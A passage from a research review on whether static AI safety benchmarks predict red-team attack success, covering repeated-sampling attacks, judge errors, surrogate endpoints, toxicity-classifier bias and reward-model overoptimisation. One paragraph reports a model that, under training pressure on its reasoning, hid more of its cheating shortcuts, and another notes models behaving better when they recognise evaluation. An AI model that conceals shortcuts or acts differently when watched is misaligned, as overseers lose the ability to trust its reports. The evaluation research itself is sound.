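where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a failure probability close to zero, so the success rate climbs slowly. With α at 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries still leaves about 40% of the requests that had held out until then. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a similar pattern in models that make repeated attempts at mathematical problems.

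Feng and colleagues also tested a more careful version of the shortcut, which estimates each request's failure probability from a limited number of tries, applies the formula to each estimate and averages the results. This tends to understate the risk, because a request with no failures in 100 tries gets a predicted risk of zero for any number of tries. In one case, the true success rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6%. Based on 100 tries, the shortcut predicted 77.2% and the beta model predicted 89.4%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12.0 percentage points for the shortcut and 1.7 for the beta model.

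This suggests that a benchmark could predict much of what a persistent automated attacker would find if it collected 100 answers per prompt instead of one. The prediction would hold only for the same kind of prompts and the same attack, since Feng and colleagues fit α and β to a particular set of requests.

Risk also grows with the number of different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions of queries a day. They found that many prompts have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, including prompts that the model nearly always refuses. If prompt *i* has failure probability *p_i*, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is sent once is 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*), where ∏ denotes a product. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million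 chance of failure would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

Much of this risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers measured how the highest failure probabilities grow with sample size and extrapolated the trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, but benchmark prompts and red-team prompts come from different ones.

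Adaptive attacks, by people or by software, also break the assumption that tries are independent. The chance of success may rise from one try to the next, or fall once the best ideas run out. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a method that wrote its prompt once and took one answer succeeded on 32% of goals. A method that revised its prompts over five parallel searches, with up to 25 answers, succeeded on 64%. When both could use at most five answers, the first method rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. This limit also reduced the second method from five searches to one, so the number of answers cannot explain the whole reversal. A report that gave only the number of tries would omit how the attacker could use them.

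Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found an answer more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 prompts, or 1.2%. That is a share of prompts, but a user who asks once wants to know the share of answers, which readers cannot calculate from what Anthropic published.

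### Errors by the judge

So far the judge has been perfect. To see what a fallible one does to a rate, let *a* be the true share of harmful answers under the chosen criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Harmful answers make up a share *a* of the total and contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Harmless ones make up 1 − *a* and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). The expected measured rate is therefore

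TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct two equally safe systems that appear to differ. Half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Its errors are more often misses on the first system and false alarms on the second, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

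There are signs that real judges behave this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another team found that measured success rates fell when models wrote longer answers. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer would not normally make it harmless, so a plausible explanation is that the judges' error rates vary with length. Benchmark answers and red-team conversations differ in length and in many other ways, so a judge that developers have checked on one may perform quite differently on the other.

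Even if the judge has the same error rates on both tests, it distorts low and high harm rates differently. If TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, a true rate of 1% on a benchmark will be measured as about 5.9%, almost six times too high. A true rate of 50% for a red team with one try per goal will be measured as 47.5%, which is only slightly too low. If a safety change then halves the true benchmark rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.4%, and a developer might well conclude that the change did nothing. Modern models have low harm rates on most benchmarks, so this problem probably affects static tests more than successful red teams.

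Rearranging the formula gives the corrected rate, *a* = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), where *m* is the measured rate. This only helps if someone has measured the judge's errors on the same model and the same kind of test, so Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to report those errors separately for each model and each method of attack. When harm is rare, a small error in the FPR can also change the corrected rate a lot. In the example above, mistaking an FPR of 5% for 4% would more than double the corrected benchmark rate, from 1% to about 2.2%.

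Repeated tries make a false alarm on each goal much more likely. Nguyen and colleagues consider a model that never gives a harmful answer and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, then after 50 tries per goal the judge will have flagged at least one answer for 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, of the goals. On a benchmark with one answer per prompt, the same judge would flag 1%. An evaluator could easily take the difference as proof that persistent attackers defeat the model. The true inflation would usually be smaller, because real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that correctly classifies one answer to a prompt will often correctly classify similar ones.

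In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, real and spurious failures both increased with the number of answers sampled per request. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. With one answer per request, none of their three scorers counted a success. With 100 answers per request, a check for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80% and a language model with a detailed rubric on 50%. One author read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. The model therefore seems to have been much less safe than one answer per request suggested, but by that author's count, more than half of the successes in the phrase check were not real. Some of those answers were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

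### What a clean result proves

Developers sometimes run a whole benchmark and find no harmful answers. How much this proves depends on how rare the harm would be if the model were unsafe. Kaur's method compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is an elevated *p₁* or that it is an acceptable *p₀*. The chance of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p₁*)^*n* under the first and (1 − *p₀*)^*n* under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio,

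[(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)]^*n*,

which is the number by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way.

A clean benchmark run, meaning one with no harmful responses, can be strong evidence about the rate of a fairly common harm and still be almost useless for a rare one. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, with even odds at the start. A clean run on all 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate over the lower, which reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

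To find how many prompts a test needs, choose the likelihood ratio τ that would be convincing enough and require [(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)]^*n* ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln[(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)] ≤ ln τ. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p₁* − *p₀*).

The approximation holds when both rates are small. A harm ten times as rare then needs about ten times as many prompts, as Kaur's figures show.

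| Harm rates to tell apart | Prompts to cut the odds by half | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The strength of evidence required depends on the stakes. Kaur sets τ at 1 / (*L* × *O*), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and *O* is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse, and who starts from even odds, must meet the requirement in the hundredfold column. Public benchmarks can meet it for harms that occur about 1% of the time but not for those that occur 0.01% of the time, and the most feared harms may well be rarer than that.

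A clean result can even be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts, one would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A single failure is therefore fewer than either hypothesis predicts, and it still favours the lower rate almost sevenfold. For 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of about 1.5. (This concerns rates. If the question is whether the model can produce the dangerous output at all, one confirmed example settles it.)

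All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but in most benchmarks they are not. Authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean run would then cut the odds of a 1% harm rate roughly twofold instead of fourteenfold. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation, but correlation within families certainly makes a clean run weaker evidence.

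The assumption that trials are independent matters even more for red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has not run a hundred independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and counts a second only if a different person, or a fresh run of the same procedure, starts from the beginning. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose that a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an unsafe model has a 10% chance of surviving the campaign and an acceptable one has a 90% chance. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor.

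This calculation requires knowing what percentage of unsafe models the campaign breaks and what percentage of acceptable ones. If the same campaign also broke 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. A red team that breaks almost every model is therefore poor at telling safe models from unsafe ones. A laboratory can estimate the first percentage by running the campaign against a model that it knows to be unsafe, though Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing so. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better, its good behaviour is also weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

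Larger samples do not reduce the remaining gap, which is the difference between the test's prompts and the requests people will actually send. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that causes harm only on a kind of request that the test almost never includes and users almost always send. The test could find no harm even though nearly every user received harmful answers. A benchmark that finds no harm limits the harm rate for prompts like its own. Applying that limit to red-teaming or ordinary use requires separate evidence about how the two sets of requests are related.

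### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In a medical trial, the outcome that matters, such as death from heart disease, may take years to observe, so researchers often measure something quicker and cheaper, such as cholesterol. Medical researchers have studied these substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, for decades. A benchmark harm rate has the same role when a developer uses it instead of a slow and expensive red team to decide whether a safety change worked.

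*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate. A test for no treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. Once a researcher knows a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the true outcome. Applied to language models, this condition, now called the Prentice criterion, would require two models with the same benchmark score to be equally easy to attack, even if only one had received the safety change.

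Correlation is much weaker than this. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome in both the treated and the untreated group and still give the wrong direction for the treatment's effect. In each group, the points lie on a straight line, but the two lines have different slopes. Suppose the attack success rate is exactly 10 times the benchmark harm rate for every model without a safety change, and 25 times for every model with it. A model that goes from 4% to 2% on the benchmark after the change then goes from 40% to 50% under attack. A developer who had studied only the unchanged models would find a perfect correlation and predict a fall to 20%. If the Prentice criterion holds, the two lines coincide and this reversal cannot happen.

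Medicine has cases of this kind. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed it would protect the heart. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. In a trial of the drug finasteride, fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of the men on the drug had the high-grade form, which is more likely to kill. A count of all cancers could therefore fall while deaths rose. Something similar could happen with a benchmark that counts every harmful answer equally, if a safety change removed many trivial failures but left the serious ones.

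Baker and Kramer warn about applying a surrogate to a new class of treatment. Statins and hormone therapy both lower cholesterol. Cholesterol was a good guide to the effect of statins, which reduce heart attacks and deaths, but a bad guide to the effect of hormone therapy, presumably because the hormones also acted on the heart in some other way. Similarly, a benchmark that correctly predicted the effect of training a model to refuse may be no guide to the effect of a system prompt or an output filter. The fourteen-conversation prompt that improved static scores in 2021 without noticeably helping against crowdworkers would fit this pattern, although the two experiments used different baselines.

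The correlation across models may also come from a common cause. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the Prentice approach ignores causes shared by the surrogate and the final outcome, so even a surrogate that meets the criterion may mislead. For language models, an obvious candidate is how much effort a company puts into safety. A company that puts in a lot of effort will probably do well both on benchmarks and against attackers, so the two scores will correlate across companies. This correlation would not show that raising one score in a given model raises the other.

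The Prentice criterion is also difficult to check. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". A more direct test is to collect many past trials that measured both outcomes and check whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true outcome. Candidate surrogates often fail this test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that they usually predict outcomes acceptably for individual patients, but less often predict the effects of treatments.

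The equivalent for language models would be a collection of safety changes, each tested before and after with the same benchmark and a comparable red team. A high correlation across fifty unmodified models would not be a substitute, because those data include no interventions. Baker and Kramer note that medicine seldom has enough trials for the method to give precise answers. Model developers are better placed because they can modify a model and run both tests within weeks, whereas a heart drug trial may take years. So far, however, experiments using both measures have tested only a handful of changes, with different models, benchmarks and attackers, so they cannot support such an analysis.

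## Automatic toxicity scores and human judgement

The toxicity score is one of the oldest proxies for harm in language models. Since 2020, researchers have filtered, trained and steered models to lower it, and some have also asked people to rate the same text. Their results show how a proxy's agreement with human judgement changes once developers optimise for it. This comparison is narrower than one between a benchmark and a red team, because the classifier and the raters score the same text and nobody is attacking the model.

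### What the score measures

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they scored the candidates with the Perspective classifier and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut the sentences in half and scored the openings again, labelling the roughly 22,000 that scored 0.5 or more as "toxic". They also used Perspective to score the models' continuations, so the selection of sentences, the labelling of openings and the evaluation of models all depend on one classifier.

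Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend on the worst of the 25 continuations, so a model that rarely produces toxic text can still score high. If continuations were independent and the chance of toxicity were the same for every opening, a 2.7% chance per continuation would be enough to give GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic openings. Taking the worst of 25 also magnifies the effect of the classifier's false alarms, as it would with any fallible judge.

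Gehman and colleagues compared the Perspective classifier's scores with their own ratings. The correlation was 0.83 on 100 web documents and 0.65 on 100 texts by GPT-2. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so a weaker match on machine-written text is unsurprising.

They treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the classifier. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. For a score *s* to give the right probability elsewhere, it needs a correction for π, the true share of toxic texts:

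P(toxic) = *s*π / [*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)].

A high toxicity score is weaker evidence that a text is toxic when the model produces fewer toxic texts. A score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of toxicity when half of the texts are toxic, 25% when a tenth are, and about 3% when one in a hundred is, assuming the classifier separates toxic from harmless text equally well in each case.

Hartmann and colleagues also found that the instructions for labelling Jigsaw's training data define toxicity more loosely than Jigsaw's public definition does. The public definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone.

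### Human ratings of detoxified models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), a team at DeepMind, tested how far the score could fall and whether people would notice. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and reduced its toxicity in three ways:

- A training filter removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
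- An output filter had the model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a second classifier rated as clean, or the cleanest of the four.
- Steering, with a method called PPLM, adjusted the model's internal representations as it wrote, to make the text less toxic by the estimate of a third, small classifier.

Together, the strictest training filter and the output filter cut toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 for toxic ones. The researchers wondered whether reducing such low scores further would be meaningful.

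They then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. High Perspective scores had become rare, so they oversampled high-scoring texts and corrected for this with weights. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each text, using a slightly adapted version of Perspective's labelling instructions. Average human ratings fell as average Perspective scores fell, and the versions ranked in nearly the same order on both. A developer who wanted to know only whether detoxification had worked, or roughly which version was least toxic, could have relied on Perspective.

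The scores matched human judgement much less well for individual texts with high scores. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were false positives. Based on the formula above, the falling share of toxic text probably explains a good part of this.

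Correlations between the raters and the classifiers give a less tidy picture.

| Version of the model | Perspective and raters | Second classifier and raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Training filter and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Training filter, output filter and steering | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Output filter only | 0.35 | 0.62 |
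| Steering only | 0.59 | 0.54 |

With 300 texts per version, the sampling error is roughly 0.1 either way, so the fall in correlation from 0.49 to 0.17 is unlikely to be chance. But adding the third method brought the correlation back to 0.49. The version with all three methods produced only three texts in the top quarter of the scale, so its correlation is weak evidence about high scores. Optimising against a classifier also did not always reduce that classifier's agreement with human judgement the most. The output filter used the second classifier to select text, but the filter alone lowered Perspective's agreement with human judgement and left the second classifier's intact.

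Human ratings were also an imperfect standard. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.49 for the standard model. The instructions left raters unsure about sarcasm, neutral reports of war or crime, quotations of toxic text, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. Some errors came from the benchmark's design. Stopping after 20 tokens can cut a harmless word down to a swear word, and it often leaves too little context to judge. The human study therefore used longer continuations that ended with a full sentence, and agreement between people and Perspective tended to rise with length.

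### Text by and about minority groups

Many of the false alarms involved words for minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2% for the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers reread 50 of these flagged texts and considered 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and 34% unclear. Jigsaw had known about this kind of error for years. Hartmann and colleagues recount that its early tests found that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

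A classifier with this bias also changes what a filtered model learns. Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The standard model had nearly the same loss on sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414). Filtering the training data raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

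Human ratings and classifier scores also differed on dialect. The team gave the models openings from tweets in African-American English and in "White-Aligned English", the researchers' term for English closer to that of white Americans. After strict filtering, the toxicity probability from Perspective, the classifier, was 0.22 for continuations of the African-American English tweets and 0.14 for the others. Human raters gave them average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. With only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, the study could have missed a small difference.

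In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar side effects when they tested four detoxification methods on OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which also rises when a model predicts text poorly. Steering with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without GeDi, another of the methods, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at the highest strength they tried, the ratio was almost 400.

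Crowdworkers judged the detoxified models' continuations less toxic than those of the original GPT-2, but generally less fluent and less relevant to the opening. The loss of quality was worse for openings in African-American English. Xu and colleagues traced this to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with the dialect often mislabel it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments are about minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the groups with toxicity.

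A toxicity benchmark that relies on the same kind of classifier cannot detect this damage. It may even give a better score to a model that never mentions gay people, because the classifier wrongly flags some of those mentions as toxic.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

Random error is enough to separate a proxy from its target. Suppose that a classifier's score, reversed so that higher is better, equals an answer's true quality *X* plus an unrelated error *Z*. Selecting answers with high scores selects for good answers and for lucky errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that if both are normally distributed around zero, the expected true quality of an answer with score *x* is

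*x* × Var(*X*) / [Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)],

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. A gain of 2 points then overstates the true improvement by 1 point, and a gain of 10 overstates it by 5. The gap widens, but true quality still improves.

Optimising a language model against an automatic score can eventually lower its true quality. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this with reward models, also called preference models. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the "true" scores. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n*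 answers. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers measured optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the true score closely follows

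*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Distance *d* | Answers sampled per prompt (approximate) | True score |
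| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results of a test with up to 60,000 well. For reinforcement learning the curve is *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better true scores and less over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the true score. Both studies used a model in place of human judgement, so the exact shape of the curve for real people is less certain.

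*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true one. DeepMind's detoxified models do not seem to have reached that stage, since human ratings of toxicity kept improving along with Perspective's scores. They fit the milder case, in which the proxy exaggerates a real gain. Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting text by and about minorities, a loss that neither toxicity measure covers. Over-optimisation is also a poor explanation for why the 2021 prompt lowered toxicity scores without noticeably hindering attackers, because nobody had tuned that prompt to the score.

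Optimisation can also hide the behaviour that a proxy is meant to reveal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. This cut the model's use of words associated with cheating by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

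### Changes to the classifier

A model's toxicity score can change even if the model stays the same, because the classifier that scores its text may be retrained. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective, which Jigsaw had retrained since 2020, often without telling users. Perspective had originally counted 21,744 of the dataset's sentence openings as toxic, but in February 2023 it counted only 11,676. The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring it had 5,228.

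These changes affected published rankings. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing RealToxicityPrompts continuations of 37 models from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks that was then about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old ranking still identified them.

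Changes to Perspective also affected comparisons between detoxification methods. The paper on one method, UDDIA, copied competing methods' scores from an earlier paper that had used an older version of Perspective. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its text a few months after publication. When they scored every method with the same version, UDDIA looked worse relative to its competitors than in the original paper, and a method based on further training with non-toxic text looked better.

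Researchers often scored new continuations with the current classifier but kept the 2020 labels for the openings. The current classifier no longer rated many of the openings labelled "toxic" as toxic, so models appeared to cope with toxic openings better than they did. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control results change.

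Researchers will soon be unable to score a new model's answers with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and the company will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool as one reason for the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts.

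No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name, which would recreate the problem with HELM. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, take a written policy as part of their input. Evaluators can therefore state exactly what they mean by harm, but scores produced under different policies cannot be compared. Hartmann and colleagues advise using human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers with public weights. They also want anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity to publish its settings and instructions.

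### The case for classifiers

Classifiers are cheap and fast. Perspective, for example, was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. Gehman and colleagues used it to search at least 80 gigabytes of training text for toxicity, which no team of raters could have read. A fixed version of a classifier also gives the same text the same score every time, so it can detect small changes that would be lost among differences between raters. Perspective's failures arose partly because Jigsaw changed it without keeping old versions available. Evaluators can avoid this problem by storing a copy of an open model.

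Automatic toxicity scores are reasonably good at detecting crude abuse in ordinary English. The correlation of 0.83 on web text is high for such a subjective quality, and Perspective beat academic models at finding hate speech in realistic conditions, though it still did badly in absolute terms. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective failed worst where meaning depends on context, such as replies that quote abuse to condemn it, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and hatred expressed without hateful words. Perspective was also uneven across languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

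Human rating costs money and can also affect raters' well-being. Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters, and 62% reported at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language. A classifier can greatly reduce how much people have to read by selecting a smaller sample for them. If the sample contains only high-scoring texts, however, raters can correct false alarms but will never see the harmful text that the classifier missed.

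## How far static benchmarks agree with one another

If two benchmarks rank the same models very differently, they cannot both match a red team's ranking closely. A weak correlation between a benchmark and a red team could therefore mean that attackers find problems that fixed prompts miss, or that the benchmark measures harmfulness badly. Comparing benchmarks with each other helps to separate these explanations. It also takes less work than red-teaming, because nobody has to attack the models.

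### The limit that reliability sets

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models, not from error. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how unreliable measurement weakens a correlation. Treat each score as a true value plus an error. If the errors have no relation to the true values or to each other, then

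measured correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two reliabilities. The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the measured one cannot exceed √(*r*₁ × *r*₂). A benchmark with a reliability of 0.6 and a red team with a reliability of 0.7 would have a correlation of at most about 0.65, even if they measured exactly the same property.

This limit is a rough guide. Two tests that use the same judge share some of its errors, which can push their correlation above the limit. Estimates of reliability are also noisy. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) divides the correlation between each pair of defences by √(*r*₁ × *r*₂) to recover the true correlation, and gets impossible values above 1 for 8 of 21 pairs. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), the same correction gives impossible values for 70 of 100 classes of images. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which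 compares AI judges with human workers, derives a maximum correlation of 0.30 from a reliability of 0.093, but warns that this figure depends on its assumptions.

Geometry gives a looser limit that needs no assumptions about error. If two benchmarks have a correlation of *c* across a set of models, they cannot both correlate above √[(1 + *c*)/2] with red-team results for the same models. For *c* = 0.3, the limit is 0.81.

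Reliability also depends on what counts as error. A benchmark with hundreds of prompts is usually reliable in the sense that a model gets nearly the same score on a rerun. But a scorer that misclassifies long refusals as harmful answers will do so on every run. Anyone measuring harmfulness in general has to count such quirks as error, and they become visible only when someone tests the same models on a different benchmark.

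### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

Two benchmarks usually differ in both prompts and scorer, so comparing their published scores cannot show which of the two causes a disagreement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two effects by running every prompt set from five benchmarks with every scorer, for 25 combinations. They chose benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI companies, and so might be expected to measure much the same thing.

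The researchers tested 13 open models: four ordinary assistants, three whose makers had edited the weights to remove refusals, and six that developers had trained further, some for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answer, so chance variation in the answers could not cause differences between scorers. They converted every score to safe or unsafe, counting 4 or 5 as unsafe for the one scorer that used a five-point scale.

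The scorers define unsafe answers very differently. HarmEval's scorer flags anything that raises an ethical concern, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, and it gave an unsafe rate of 97% for answers to its own prompts. The other four scorers gave rates of about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% for the same answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from comparisons that required it to distinguish between models, but kept its prompts.

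Changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts. The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers when the prompts were fixed, and 0.099 across prompt sets when the scorer was fixed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave *p* = 0.05, so the researchers call the difference suggestive. The difference was small for the ordinary assistants and largest for the models without refusals and those trained for special fields. The experiment cannot show which part of a scorer was responsible, because the judge, rubric, scale and examples all changed together.

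Scores depended much more on the choice of scorer for some prompt sets than for others. The average standard deviation across scorers was 0.197 for answers to HarmEval's prompts and 0.107 for answers to StrongREJECT's. StrongREJECT selected requests with specific answers that someone could check. HarmEval kept prompts that scored above 0.7 on the toxicity classifier Perspective, which selects for offensive wording rather than for requests where a harmful answer is easy to recognise. Using a proxy to choose prompts can therefore make scores less consistent, even if the proxy isn't used in scoring.

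Models at the extremes ranked consistently across combinations of prompts and scorer. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One finance model's rank varied by nine places, and another finance model and a medical one each moved by up to six. A buyer would rarely need a benchmark to tell an ordinary assistant from a model without refusals, but choosing between two reasonable candidates is harder, and their ranking depended heavily on the test.

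### Agreement within a category of harm

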